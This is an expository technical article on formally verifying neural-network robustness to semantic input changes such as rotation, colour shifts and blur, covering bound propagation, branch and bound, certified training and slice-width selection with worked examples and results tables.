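# Formal verification of robustness to semantic input changes in large neural networks

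## What it means to verify robustness to a meaningful change

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a precisely stated requirement. Engineers have long used it on processor designs, compilers and operating-system kernels. Researchers now also apply it to neural networks, where most of the work concerns robustness, the requirement that a small change to the input should not change the network's answer.

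A *semantic change* is a change to an input that a person can describe and that should leave the right answer the same, such as a camera tilting by a few degrees, dusk falling on a road, or a customer rewording a question. The changes that matter in practice are often of this kind, and networks are less accurate on them than their ordinary test scores suggest. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) rotated test photographs by at most 30 degrees and shifted them by at most about a tenth of their size. They tried 775 combinations on each photograph and counted the worst result. A standard classifier's accuracy fell from 93% to 3% on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and from 76% to 31% on the larger ImageNet collection.

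Much bigger models also have trouble with rotation. *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026) tested whether models could tell if two pictures showed the same character when one was rotated by 10 to 90 degrees. On printed letters, GPT-5.2 recognised 53% of the true matches and Gemini-2.5-Pro recognised 79%. Recognising that one picture is a rotation of another is a somewhat different skill from giving both pictures the same label.

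The goal of verification is to prove that no change of a given kind and size alters the network's answer, which is a stronger statement than any test score.

### Networks, parameters and the margin

A neural network is a stack of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, forms several weighted sums of them, adds a constant called a bias to each sum, and passes each result through a simple function called the activation. Much verification research deals with the ReLU activation, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with zero. Each weighted sum, together with its bias and activation, is a neuron. Training sets the weights and biases, which are called the network's parameters. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has 1,001,000 parameters, and large language models have billions.

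Even a tiny network can be hard to understand from its parameters. *Verification of Neural Networks*, a set of lecture notes (Bollig, 2026), gives two networks of the same shape, each with two inputs, three ReLU neurons, one output and thirteen parameters. The first computes the maximum of its inputs exactly, as ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂). The second has weights such as 0.33 and 1.13. It returns 3.049 for (3, 2), 9.026 for (4, 9) and 92.79 for (4, 93), so it appears to approximate the maximum. It is hard to tell from the parameters whether the output stays close to the maximum for every pair of inputs, and testing more pairs will not settle the question.

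A classifier's last layer produces one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the answer. The *margin* is the score of the right class minus the highest score of any other class. Writing fⱼ(x) for the score of class j on input x, and c for the right class,

margin(x) = f_c(x) − max over j ≠ c of fⱼ(x).

If a network gives a photograph a score of 7.1 for "stop sign" and 4.8 for the next-highest label, the margin is 2.3. The network's answer stays "stop sign" as long as the margin is above zero, so we can check whether the label changes by checking the sign of the margin.

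### The problem stated formally

A proof needs a *specification*, a precise statement of what is to be proved. Specifying that an image classifier should recognize dogs correctly would require a mathematical definition of which pictures show a dog. Bollig points out that such a definition is enormously hard to write, and that anyone who managed it would probably not need the network. A robustness specification avoids this problem by starting from one picture with a known label and requiring only that the label stay the same under the allowed changes.

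Let g be the change and e its parameters, so that g(x, e) is the input that results from applying the change to x at setting e. For a rotation, e is an angle. For brightness and contrast together, e is a pair of numbers. Let I be the range of settings to cover. The *perturbation set* is everything g can produce from x as e runs through I, and the specification is

margin(g(x, e)) > 0 for every e in I.

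Equivalently, the smallest value of the margin over I must be positive. *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations* (Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues, 2019) states the problem in essentially this form. There, c is the network's own answer on the unchanged image, so the proofs establish that this answer is stable, whether or not it is correct.

The statement applies only to one network, one starting input and one range I, so a proof for rotations of one photograph by up to 10 degrees does not cover a rotation of 11 degrees or a different photograph. The change g may come from a formula, as with rotation, or from data. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) contrasts hand-crafted changes with real-world shifts defined by a generative model, which is a network that produces realistic inputs from a short list of numbers. In both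 cases, people choose I, and no proof can check their choice. For example, a handwritten 6 rotated by 180 degrees becomes a 9, so a proof that the network still classifies it as a 6 would prove that the network is wrong.

### Why a grid of tests leaves gaps

A rotation can be tested at many angles but not at all of them, because the angle varies continuously. Exhaustive testing can prove robustness when a change has finitely many settings. A shift by whole pixels is one such change, and Mohapatra and colleagues tried every shift on small images in an average of under a second and a half.

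Angles vary continuously, so testing any finite list of them leaves gaps. Mohapatra and colleagues imagine a tester who tries a million evenly spaced angles between 0 and 90 degrees. Even if the network's output is correct at 30 degrees and at 30.00009 degrees, it could still be wrong at an angle in between.

Testing a grid of angles proves robustness over the whole range only when combined with a limit on how fast the margin can change between them, called a *Lipschitz constant*. Suppose the margin is at least 0.1 at every tested angle, the angles are 0.001 degrees apart, and the margin cannot change by more than 100 per degree. Every angle in the range is within 0.0005 degrees of a tested one, so the margin is at least 0.1 − 100 × 0.0005 = 0.05 across the whole range. The limit of 100 is hard to establish because it has to hold for the whole computation from angle to pixels to scores, and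 a limit that is guaranteed to hold for a deep network is usually far too large to be useful.

Searches that follow the slope of the network's error can also miss failures. They reliably find nearly worst-case changes when they can adjust each pixel separately. Engstrom and colleagues found them unreliable for rotations and shifts, because the error has many lesser peaks as the angle varies, and the search can stop at one of them. Testing a plain grid of rotations and shifts found many more failures. A search that finds no failures is therefore weak evidence of robustness, and weaker for rotation than for pixel noise.

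### Why a pixel-distance ball is the wrong set

Most verification research uses a different perturbation set, the *pixel-distance ball*, which contains all images within a fixed distance ε of the original. In the most common version, the ℓ∞ ball, each pixel's value may change by at most ε, independently of the others. Other versions limit the total change (ℓ1) or the straight-line distance (ℓ2). The ball is mathematically convenient and describes faint noise fairly well.

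An ℓ∞ ball is a poor way to represent a rotation. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel and colleagues, 2026) tracks a single pixel in a picture of a traffic sign as the camera rotates through 10 degrees. The pixel goes from black to white and then to grey as the sign's features pass across it. If black is 0 and white is 1, the pixel's value changes by 1, so an ℓ∞ ball large enough to contain the rotated picture must have radius 1. That ball contains every possible image, including pictures of other signs, and no useful network gives them all the same label. Durand and colleagues argue more generally that a ball large enough to contain a geometric change also contains so many other images that the resulting bounds prove nothing.

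A ball small enough for proofs to succeed leaves out the rotated pictures, and robustness inside the ball does not reliably extend to them. Rowe, Thérien and colleagues (2022), in *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations*, attacked two CIFAR-10 classifiers trained against pixel noise. The classifiers kept 54% and 57% accuracy under a standard pixel attack, but 15.5% and 18.5% under the worst rotation and shift from a grid. A classifier without this training scored zero against the pixel attack but kept 26% under rotation and shift, so in this comparison the pixel training was associated with slightly worse results on the semantic change.

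Changes in colour and lighting raise a subtler difficulty, which a two-pixel image can illustrate. Suppose the pixels are 0.6 and 0.4, and the margin is the first minus the second, so it starts at 0.2. A brightness change adds the same amount e to both pixels, where e can be anywhere in [−0.2, 0.2].

A verifier (a program that tries to prove a specification or find a counterexample) might first work out the range of each pixel. The first runs from 0.4 to 0.8 and the second from 0.2 to 0.6. If the verifier then treats the two as independent, the worst case pairs the lowest first pixel with the highest second pixel:

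0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2.

The bound is negative, so there is no proof. Now keep the shared parameter and write the margin in terms of e:

(0.6 + e) − (0.4 + e) = 0.2.

The e cancels. The margin is 0.2 at every brightness, and the specification is proved.

The arithmetic in the first attempt was exact, but it was applied to the wrong set of images. The image (0.4, 0.6) has a margin of −0.2 and lies in the ball of radius 0.2 around the original, but no brightness change can produce it, because one pixel must darken while the other brightens. The mismatch is far worse for a real colour image. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 numbers, which the ball lets vary separately, while a brightness change moves them all with a single number. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) similarly uses shared parameters to model brightness and contrast together, sending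 every pixel value p to ψp + φ with one ψ and one φ for the whole image.

Mohapatra and colleagues measured how much the shared parameter helps when verifying trained networks. For each test image, they searched for the largest colour change they could certify. The table gives their averages for a six-layer CIFAR-10 network with 2,048 neurons per layer. Hue has been converted to degrees on the colour wheel, while saturation and lightness run from 0 to 1.

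| What the verifier works with | Hue | Saturation | Lightness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel-distance ball | 0.2° | 0.002 | 0.0004 |
| A separate range for each pixel | 1.7° | 0.004 | 0.001 |
| The shared parameter | 21° | 0.101 | 0.047 |
| The shared parameter, range split into pieces | 58° | 0.314 | 0.244 |
| Smallest change at which a grid search found a failure | 87° | 0.342 | 0.263 |

The first four rows are guarantees, and the last is an upper bound, since the true limit cannot exceed a change known to cause a failure. For lightness, the shared parameter and splitting together raise the certified figure from almost zero to within a tenth of that bound. The network was small and its ordinary accuracy modest (the CIFAR-10 models in the study scored 60 to 70%), but all five rows concern the same network, so they can be compared fairly.

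### Interval bounds, linear relaxation and branch and bound

In the two-pixel example the margin was a plain difference. In a real network it depends on the input through layers of ReLUs, and a verifier cannot simply cancel terms. What it does instead is *bound propagation*: it computes, layer by layer, limits that the values inside the network cannot exceed for any input in the set. A single neuron shows the main techniques. Let

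margin(e) = ReLU(e) − 0.5e + 0.1, with e in [−0.5, 0.5].

For positive e this equals 0.5e + 0.1, and for negative e it equals −0.5e + 0.1. Its true minimum is therefore 0.1, at e = 0, so the specification is true. The task is to prove this using steps that would also work on a network with a million neurons.

*Interval bounds* are the method that needs the least computation. The verifier finds the lowest and highest value of each term separately, then adds up the worst ones. ReLU(e) lies between 0 and 0.5, and −0.5e lies between −0.25 and 0.25, so the margin is at least 0 − 0.25 + 0.1 = −0.15. Because this bound is negative, it does not prove robustness. ReLU(e) is lowest when e is zero or less, but −0.5e is lowest when e is 0.5. As with the two pixels, the calculation does not account for both terms containing the same e.

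The looseness of interval bounds compounds with depth. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, give a small example. If x₁ and x₂ both lie between −1 and 1, the sum of (x₁ + x₂) and (x₁ − x₂) is 2x₁, which lies between −2 and 2, but interval arithmetic gives −4 to 4. They also measured the effect in trained networks by replacing tighter bounds with interval bounds at some inner layers. With two layers, the final bounds matched the originals to within rounding error. With four layers they were off by about 5, and with six by more than 700.

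*Linear relaxation* keeps the dependence on e by replacing the bent ReLU with straight lines above and below it. The lines depend on the range [l, u] of the number z that enters the ReLU, and Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, distinguish three cases:

- If u ≤ 0, the output is always 0.
- If l ≥ 0, the output is always z.
- If l < 0 < u, the neuron is *unstable*. The line from (l, 0) to (u, u) lies above the ReLU, and any line αz with a slope α between 0 and 1 lies below it.

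Only unstable neurons introduce error. In the example l = −0.5 and u = 0.5, so the neuron is unstable, and because ReLU(e) enters the margin with a plus sign, a lower bound on the margin needs the lower line. Substituting αe for ReLU(e) gives

margin(e) ≥ (α − 0.5)e + 0.1.

The right-hand side is linear in e, so its minimum is at one end of the range. With slope α = 0 it is −0.5e + 0.1, which falls to −0.15 at e = 0.5. With slope 1 it is 0.5e + 0.1, which falls to −0.15 at e = −0.5. Both slopes give valid lower bounds, but negative bounds can't prove robustness. With slope 0.5 the e terms cancel and the bound is 0.1, which is the exact minimum and proves robustness because it is positive. Any slope strictly between 0.3 and 0.7 also gives a positive bound.

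In a full network, the verifier works backwards from the margin, much as training does when it computes gradients. At each layer, it replaces every unstable ReLU with its lower or upper line, depending on the sign of the ReLU's contribution, then substitutes the weighted sum that feeds the ReLU. It continues until the input is the only variable left in the expression. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports that one such pass takes about as long as an ordinary gradient computation. The verifier is free to choose a slope α for each unstable neuron, and can adjust these slopes step by step to raise the bound. The α in α,β-CROWN, the best-known verifier of this kind, refers to these slopes.

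When good slopes are not enough to settle a problem, a verifier can use *branch and bound*, which splits the problem into smaller cases and bounds each one. Suppose the verifier had kept the poor slope of 0 in the example, with its bound of −0.15, and then split the range at zero. For e in [−0.5, 0], the ReLU outputs exactly 0 and the margin is −0.5e + 0.1. For e in [0, 0.5], it outputs exactly e and the margin is 0.5e + 0.1. Neither case needs a relaxation, and the minimum margin in each is 0.1, so the margin is positive over the whole range. Splitting would also work with interval bounds, but a verifier that always cuts a piece in half would need four pieces ([−0.5, 0], [0, 0.125], [0.125, 0.25] and [0.25, 0.5]) where the linear bounds needed two. Verifiers constantly face this trade-off, because bounds that take less computation leave more cases to check.

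One option is to split a neuron, as above, into the case where its input is negative and the case where it is not. When the constraints on the input are themselves linear, splitting every unstable neuron leaves only linear problems, so Wang and colleagues can guarantee an eventual answer. Their β parameters include the condition that a neuron's input is negative in the bound computation without a slow external solver, which made verification up to a thousand times faster than earlier branch and bound methods.

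A verifier can also split the range of e itself, and semantic changes often make this necessary. Mohapatra and colleagues proved that when a single pass of linear relaxation certifies a set of images, it also certifies every weighted average of those images. Averaging a picture with strongly rotated copies of itself can produce an image that belongs to a different class, so no single pass can certify a wide range of angles, however tight its linear bounds are. The verifier has to divide the range into narrow slices.

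Splitting thirty unstable neurons can produce over a billion combinations of cases. Exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method avoids this kind of growth in the worst case. In practice, most combinations never have to be checked separately, because a positive bound on a large case also holds for every smaller case inside it. A graphics processor can also bound tens of thousands of cases at once.

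### Sound, complete and certified

A verifier is *sound* if it never reports a false specification as proved. All three techniques above are sound because every lower bound they compute is at or below the true value. A verifier is *complete* if, given enough time, it always either proves the specification or finds a counterexample. Interval bounds and linear relaxation without splitting are sound but incomplete. When they return −0.15, either the specification is false or the bound is too loose to prove it.

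α,β-CROWN combines the approaches in order of cost. According to Li, Zhong and colleagues, it typically starts by searching for a counterexample, since finding one ends the matter. If the search fails, it runs one pass of bound propagation, and if that is inconclusive it turns to branch and bound, up to a time limit. When the time runs out the result is "unknown". Completeness is a promise about unlimited time, and on a large network the practical outcome of a complete verifier is very often a timeout.

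The scoring in the field's annual competition puts heavy weight on soundness. Each problem consists of a network, a specification and a time limit. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a correct answer earned 10 points, no answer earned 0 and a wrong answer lost 150, so one false proof cancelled the points from fifteen correct answers. α,β-CROWN placed first among thirteen tools.

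The organisers also describe a problem with what counts as proof. Verification algorithms mostly model networks in exact real arithmetic, but computers round numbers when they run them, so the results can differ when the margin is close to zero. Earlier contests accepted counterexamples that exceeded the input limits by up to a tiny tolerance, so in principle one tool could prove a specification, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. The 2026 rules require the input to satisfy the limits exactly and specify which software evaluates the network. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this makes borderline cases reproducible but does not resolve them.

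A *certificate* is a guarantee for one input over a stated perturbation set. For a whole network, researchers report *certified accuracy*, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and the verifier certifies. This is a lower bound on the share that is truly robust, since some inputs without a certificate may be robust too. Accuracy under attack is an upper bound, because an attack can miss perturbations that change the classification. Suppose a network classifies 90 of 100 test images correctly, a verifier certifies 60 of those, and an attack breaks 20 of the other 30. The number of truly robust images is then between 60 and 70, since neither method settled the remaining ten.

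Training a network to be easy to verify can improve its certified accuracy, but often makes it much less accurate overall. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) reports that the best accuracy from such training on CIFAR-10 is typically half that of standard training. A network can therefore have a high share of its correct answers certified and still be so inaccurate that few people would want to use it, so that share needs to be read together with the network's accuracy.

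### Three strengths of guarantee

"Verified" can refer to claims of quite different strength. These differences matter more as networks grow, because the strongest claims are the first to become impractical to prove.

A **deterministic proof** covers every setting e in the range, with no element of chance. The examples above are deterministic proofs. If the verifier's code is correct and rounding errors do not invalidate the proof, no counterexample can exist in that range.

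A **certificate with a known error probability** comes from a procedure that uses random samples. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of the field, defines such a procedure as one that answers "not verified" with probability at least 1 − α whenever a counterexample exists, where α is a small number fixed in advance, such as 0.001. (This α is unrelated to the slopes.) The probability is over the procedure's random samples, so α = 0.001 does not mean that 0.1% of angles fail. Errors can still add up over many uses. Running the procedure at α = 0.001 on 10,000 images that all have counterexamples could produce about ten false certificates. *NNV3* (2026), which describes a verification toolbox, places probabilistic methods midway between exact methods, which give guarantees but scale poorly, and testing, which scales but gives no guarantees.

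Some probabilistic results also make a weaker claim, covering most changes rather than all of them. Suppose a network answers correctly at 1,000 angles drawn at random from the range. If it failed at 0.7% or more of the angles in that range, the probability of 1,000 correct answers would be below 0.001. One can therefore conclude, at that error probability, that the network fails at fewer than 0.7% of angles. This conclusion is rigorous, but the network could still be wrong at every angle in a narrow band. Reading a probabilistic certificate therefore means checking both the chance that the procedure erred and whether the claim covers every change or only most of them.

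An **estimate** reports how a network performed on the inputs tested, with no bound on the error. The 3% accuracy that Engstrom and colleagues found under rotation is an estimate of worst-case accuracy, and so are the scores of large commercial models on rotated letters. Estimates are available for a network of any size because they require only its outputs. An estimate can disprove a robustness claim with a single confirmed failure, but it cannot prove one, even after a thousand successes.

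## Proofs for changes that a formula can describe

Rotation, blur and changes in brightness or hue can each be described by a formula that computes every pixel of the changed picture from the original picture and a setting, such as an angle. A verifier can therefore take the setting as its input instead of the pixels, which replaces thousands of numbers with one or two. How much this helps depends largely on how close the formula is to linear, because most verifiers approximate curves with straight lines.

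### Putting the change in front of the network

Semantify-NN, the method of Mohapatra and colleagues, writes the change as extra layers in front of the network. If g applies the change with setting e to a picture x, and f turns a picture into scores, the combined network computes f(g(x, e)). The starting picture x is fixed, so its pixel values are constants in the new layers and e is the only input. Because e ranges over an ordinary interval, existing verifiers can check the combined network, as long as they have linear bounds for the functions in the new layers.

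Hue is a good example. It is a colour's position on the colour wheel, which Mohapatra and colleagues measure from 0 to 6, so that one unit is 60 degrees. Suppose a pixel's hue h travels once around the wheel while its saturation and lightness stay the same. The pixel's red value stays at its highest level while h goes from 0 to 1, falls steadily until h reaches 2, stays at its lowest level until 4, rises until 5 and then stays at the top. One ReLU can produce each bend:

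r(h) = 1 − ReLU(h − 1) + ReLU(h − 2) + ReLU(h − 4) − ReLU(h − 5).

At h = 1.5 this gives 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, halfway down the slope, and at h = 3 it gives 1 − 2 + 1 = 0. The pixel's red value is d × r(h) + m, where d and m are constants that depend on its original colour. Green and blue follow the same curve, shifted by a third of the wheel. A hue change is therefore one layer of ReLUs followed by a weighted sum, which verifiers already handle. Brightness and contrast are simpler, because they need only a layer that computes ReLU(v) − ReLU(v − 1) to keep each pixel value v between 0 and 1.

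This translation is exact, and the curves have few bends, so straight lines fit them well. In the earlier table, these layers raised the certified hue change for a CIFAR-10 network from under 2 degrees to 21, and to 58 after splitting. On a traffic-sign classifier with four layers of 256 neurons, the proofs covered hue changes of up to 139 degrees after splitting, and a grid search found its first failure at 143, which left only about 4 degrees unsettled. These figures are averages over 200 images, each tested against one randomly chosen wrong class. A guarantee against every wrong class could cover a smaller range.

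### Why rotation is harder

To rotate a picture, a program takes each pixel of the new picture, finds the point in the old picture that lands there, and interpolates between the old pixels around that point. As the angle grows, the point moves along an arc from one old pixel to the next.

In Mohapatra and colleagues' version, the source point for the new pixel at (i, j), measured from the centre, is (i cos θ − j sin θ, j cos θ + i sin θ). An old pixel at distance D from this point gets the weight max(0, 1 − D), and the program divides all the weights by their total. Each old pixel's influence is therefore zero at most angles, but within a narrow band it rises to as much as 1 and falls back. A straight line that stays above such a spike must be far above the curve almost everywhere else. The new pixel's value is a sum of many spikes, so it is a jagged function of the angle.

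The curve is more jagged for bigger pictures because the same rotation moves their corner pixels further. A corner pixel of a 32 × 32 CIFAR-10 picture is about 22 pixels from the centre, so one degree of rotation moves it by 0.38 of a pixel. In a 224 × 224 picture, a common size for ImageNet, the corner is about 158 pixels from the centre and moves by 2.8 pixels, past several pixels of the original picture.

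Mohapatra and colleagues found the linear bounds very loose even over a range of two degrees. Without splitting the range, they could certify a small convolutional CIFAR-10 network (one that applies the same small filter at every position in the picture) for an average rotation of only 0.008 degrees. They estimated that good results would require splitting the range into about 40,000 pieces.

### Why one pass cannot cover a wide range

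Even with better lines, the verifier would still need to split, because a single pass that certifies a set of pictures also certifies all their weighted averages, which together form the *convex hull* of the set. The pass ends with a linear expression in the pixels that never exceeds the margin. If this expression equals 0.3 for one picture and 0.5 for another, it equals 0.4 for the picture halfway between them, so that picture has a positive margin too. The lines inside the network remain valid for the halfway picture because the input to each neuron stays within the range that the verifier computed for the two originals.

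Mohapatra and colleagues illustrate the consequence with two pictures of a handwritten 3 whose average looks like an 8. A single pass that certified both as a 3 would also certify the average as a 3. If the network correctly reads the average as an 8, no single pass can certify both pictures, so making the classifier more accurate does not help.

The simplest way to cut the range into slices is *explicit splitting*, where the verifier runs a complete pass on each slice, so the time grows in proportion to the number of slices. *Implicit splitting* is faster. The verifier still works out each neuron's limits for every slice, but it then merges those limits into one range per neuron and builds a single set of lines. This fits a jagged curve much more closely with little extra computation.

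Implicit splitting uses only one pass, so the convex hull theorem still applies. In a test on ten digit images with slices of 3 degrees, ten implicit pieces certified nothing, while twenty certified an average of 30 degrees. With slices of 1 degree, five implicit pieces were enough for 30 degrees, and fifteen were enough for 50.

For their main results, Mohapatra and colleagues used slices of half a degree with 100 implicit pieces in each. The small CIFAR-10 network's certified rotation rose from 0.008 to 10.65 degrees, while the grid search found its first failure at an average of 30.81 degrees. The network may or may not be robust between those two angles. The gap was much narrower for a traffic-sign classifier, where the proofs reached 31.5 degrees and the first failure came at 33.4, and for a two-layer network for handwritten digits, where the figures were 46.2 and 51.4.

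### Fitting lines to each pixel's curve

Semantify-NN bounds the sines, square roots and divisions in the rotation formula one at a time, and the looseness of each bound adds to the next. DeepG (Balunović and colleagues, 2019) avoids this by treating a pixel's value as a single function of the angle. According to *Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2026), DeepG samples this function and fits a line to the samples, bounds how far the function can stray from the line between samples, and shifts the line by that amount.

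Suppose the program samples one pixel at rotations of 0, 1 and 2 degrees and gets 0.2, 0.6 and 0.4. Of all lines that stay at or below these samples, 0.2 + 0.1θ is the closest on average. The true curve could still dip below this line between the samples. To find out how far, the program uses the rotation formula and the pixel values to derive a limit on how fast the gap between the curve and the line can change. Suppose this limit is 0.5 per degree.

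The program now cuts the range into pieces 0.1 degrees wide and measures the gap at the midpoint of each. Every angle is within 0.05 degrees of a midpoint, so the gap there is at most 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025 lower than the one measured at that midpoint. If the smallest measured gap is −0.01, the true gap is never below −0.035. Lowering the line by 0.035 gives 0.165 + 0.1θ, which is below the curve at every angle in the range. The program finds an upper line in the same way.

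The shift makes the bounds sound, which sampling alone could not do. DeepG also reduces the work in this step by repeatedly splitting only the piece with the worst bound until the remaining uncertainty is below a chosen tolerance. This produces a pair of lines for every pixel, all depending on the same θ, which a verifier can propagate through the network.

*Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (Batten, Zheng et al., 2024) uses the same method, but with two lines on each side instead of one. In the example, the best single line above the samples has to pass through 0.6 at 1 degree, like the flat line at 0.6. The lines 0.2 + 0.4θ and 0.8 − 0.2θ are both valid upper bounds for the samples, and the lower of the two touches all three. Using both lines halves the area between the upper and lower bounds. More lines would tighten the bounds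 further, but the region they allow is always convex, so it always contains the averages of the rotated pictures. Over a wide range of angles, those averages can belong to another class.

Batten and colleagues tested the method on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with rotations of up to 30 degrees. The network had two convolutional layers and a layer of 200 neurons, with roughly 660,000 parameters in total. DeepG had certified 87.8% of the 98 correctly classified images. Single lines with a more exact verifier raised this to 90.8%, and double lines raised it to 92.9%, which is two more images. For a mixture of rotation and shearing (slanting the picture) on CIFAR-10, the corresponding figures were 54.2%, 65.0% and 66.0%, so almost all of the gain came from the verifier.

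The second line matters more when slices are wide. All the results so far came from cutting the range into several slices. Batten and colleagues also tried to cover a whole range with one call to the verifier, using 50 digit images and a network with two small convolutional layers. Going from one line to two raised the certified share of images from 20% to 48% for rotation by 10 degrees, from 18% to 50% for a shear, and from 0% to 32% for a small shift. With two lines, the average time per image ranged from 17 to 28 minutes depending on the change, with a limit of 30 minutes.

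### Finer slices or tighter bounds

Batten and colleagues chose tighter bounds because every extra slice required another slow call to the verifier. This reason is weaker if the calls become fast. Cohen and colleagues at Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, who want to verify networks that detect runways, redesigned DeepG to run on graphics processors.

DeepG calls an optimisation program to fit each pixel's lines. The best line always touches at least one sample, so Super-DeepG, a redesign of DeepG, uses a short formula to compute the best line through each sample and keeps the closest fit. It also replaces the repeated cutting with one fixed grid of pieces. Both calculations can then run for all pixels at once. The table compares methods on the same digit network, for rotations of up to 30 degrees in either direction.

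| Method | Width of each slice | Images certified, of 98 | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepG | 6° | 86 | 48.4 |
| Two lines on each side (Batten and colleagues) | 6° | 91 | 28.3 |
| Super-DeepG | 6° | 86 | 1.1 |
| DeepG | 1° | 98 | 210.7 |
| Super-DeepG | 1° | 98 | 0.4 |

The second line clearly helps when slices are 6 degrees wide, but at 1 degree, single lines are enough to certify every image that the network classifies correctly. Super-DeepG was faster in the last row than in the third only because it took 10 samples per pixel instead of 1,000. With 10 samples, the 6-degree slices took 0.13 seconds per image and certified the same 86 images. On this network, then, narrower slices were a better use of computing time than tighter bounds.

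The speed-ups are harder to interpret. Cohen and colleagues report a factor of up to 526, but they ran DeepG on an ordinary processor and Super-DeepG on a graphics processor. For rotations of up to 10 degrees on CIFAR-10, they measured 2,390 seconds per image for DeepG. *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* (Yang, Laurel and colleagues, 2022) reports only 78 seconds for DeepG over the same range, with the same percentage of images certified (65%). Super-DeepG took between 1.9 and 7.6 seconds, depending on the number of samples, which is much faster than either measurement for DeepG.

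The extra speed made larger images feasible. Cohen and colleagues applied Super-DeepG to a seven-layer network for TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes. The network, which had not been trained for geometric changes, classified 59% of the test images correctly. Super-DeepG certified 18% for rotations of up to 5 degrees, splitting the range of angles into 500 slices of 0.02 degrees and taking under four seconds per image. It certified 36% for scale changes of up to 2% and 48% for shearing of up to 2%.

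### Training networks that are easier to verify

Yang and colleagues' verifier, FGV, uses an enormous number of much finer slices to compensate for its interval bounds, which are the loosest kind. For a given slice, the mixing weights for a rotation depend on the image's size but not its contents, so FGV computes them once and reuses them for every image in a batch. Typically more than 99% of these weights are zero, so it stores only the others.

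This made verification fast enough to use during training. At each step, the training program draws a random angle θ and forms a narrow slice from θ − ν to θ + ν. It then minimises a weighted sum of two errors:

κ × (error on the picture rotated by θ) + (1 − κ) × (worst possible error over the slice).

The worst-case error is calculated from the interval bounds, using the lowest possible score for the correct class and the highest for every other class. The weight κ balances ordinary accuracy against ease of proof. Over many steps, the random slices cover the whole range.

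On MNIST, the resulting network had 94.2% certified accuracy for rotations of up to 30 degrees. FGV checked all 10,000 test images in less than a millisecond each. When Yang and colleagues combined small changes in scale, angle, contrast and brightness, certified accuracy was 92.6%, compared with 34% for DeepG on a conventionally trained network. On CIFAR-10, ordinary accuracy rose from 71% to 80% for rotations of up to 10 degrees, while the certified share stayed about the same.

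Yang and colleagues also applied the training to a network that predicts a steering angle from a road scene. This task has no classes, so the verifier bounds the predicted angle directly. For rotations of up to 2 degrees, the bounds for a network with ordinary training spanned all 180 degrees of possible steering angles. With the new training, they were 5.4 degrees wide on average. The new network's ordinary error was also 5.4 degrees, compared with 6.1 degrees for the network with ordinary training and 4.9 degrees for one trained with dropout, a common technique against overfitting.

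FGV depends heavily on this training. Cohen and colleagues ran it on the CIFAR-10 network that DeepG's developers had used. It certified at most 23% of the images, however finely they divided the range, while Super-DeepG certified 65%.

The TinyImageNet results are also evidence against relying on training alone. A seven-layer network that Yang and colleagues trained for rotation was 26% accurate, with 13% of test images certified for 5 degrees. The network that Cohen and colleagues verified had no geometric training, yet it was more than twice as accurate and had a slightly higher share of images certified. Cohen and colleagues tested only 100 images, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that better bounds can achieve much of what geometric training does for certification, with a smaller loss of accuracy.

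### Choosing the width of each slice

All these methods need someone to choose the slice width. Proofs fail if the slices are too wide, and verification takes longer than necessary if they are too narrow. The best width also varies from one part of a range to another, because wide slices work where the margin is large, but slices have to be thin close to a setting where the network fails.

VeeP, a 2022 method, predicts a suitable width as it goes. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen, in *Boosting Robustness Verification of Semantic Feature Neighborhoods*, call the amount of range certified per unit of time the *velocity*. They observed that the time for one pass grows roughly exponentially with the slice width δ on large networks, so that velocity is close to

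α × δ × exp(−β × δ).

This is largest at δ = 1/β. After each slice, VeeP re-estimates α and β from a few earlier slices, usually the most recent ones. It also estimates how the lower bound on the margin falls as slices widen. It then chooses the width with the highest predicted velocity among those whose estimated bound is positive. A bad prediction wastes time but cannot produce a false proof, because an ordinary sound verifier still checks every slice.

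Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen tested VeeP on brightness, contrast, hue, saturation and lightness, using added layers like those of Semantify-NN. Their target for each image was the smallest change at which a grid search had found a failure, since robustness can't be proved beyond that point. With a time limit of 90 minutes for most tests, VeeP certified an average of 96% of the way to this target in 29 minutes. Halving failed slices reached 74% in 54 minutes, and using equal slices reached 73% in 62 minutes.

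The largest network was a version of AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier, with 600,000 neurons and 224 × 224 pixel images. On eight graphics processors, VeeP certified 93% of the way to the target for lightness in 162 minutes, while cutting in half reached 3% in three hours. The test used only ten images, and all five changes have formulas that are smooth or have a few bends. At this image size, the layers for hue, saturation and lightness, which come before AlexNet's first layer, would have needed over 60 gigabytes of memory if stored in full, so Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen stored only the nonzero weights.

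### Blur, echoes and stretched time

A filter replaces each value in a picture or recording with a weighted sum of its neighbours. Motion blur is one example, and an echo is another. VeriS, the method in *Verifying Structural Robustness of Deep Neural Network*, which its developers presented at the software-engineering conference FSE in July 2026, verifies networks against such filters by fading them in. If x is the original and b is the fully filtered version, the changed input is

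x + z × (b − x), with z between 0 and 1.

One echo filter turns the recording (1, 2, 3, 4) into (1, 2.5, 4, 3). At z = 0.5 the input is (1, 2.25, 3.5, 3.5), and each value moves along a straight line as z changes, so the added layer needs no relaxation. The convex hull adds no other inputs, because the average of any two inputs on this path is also on the path.

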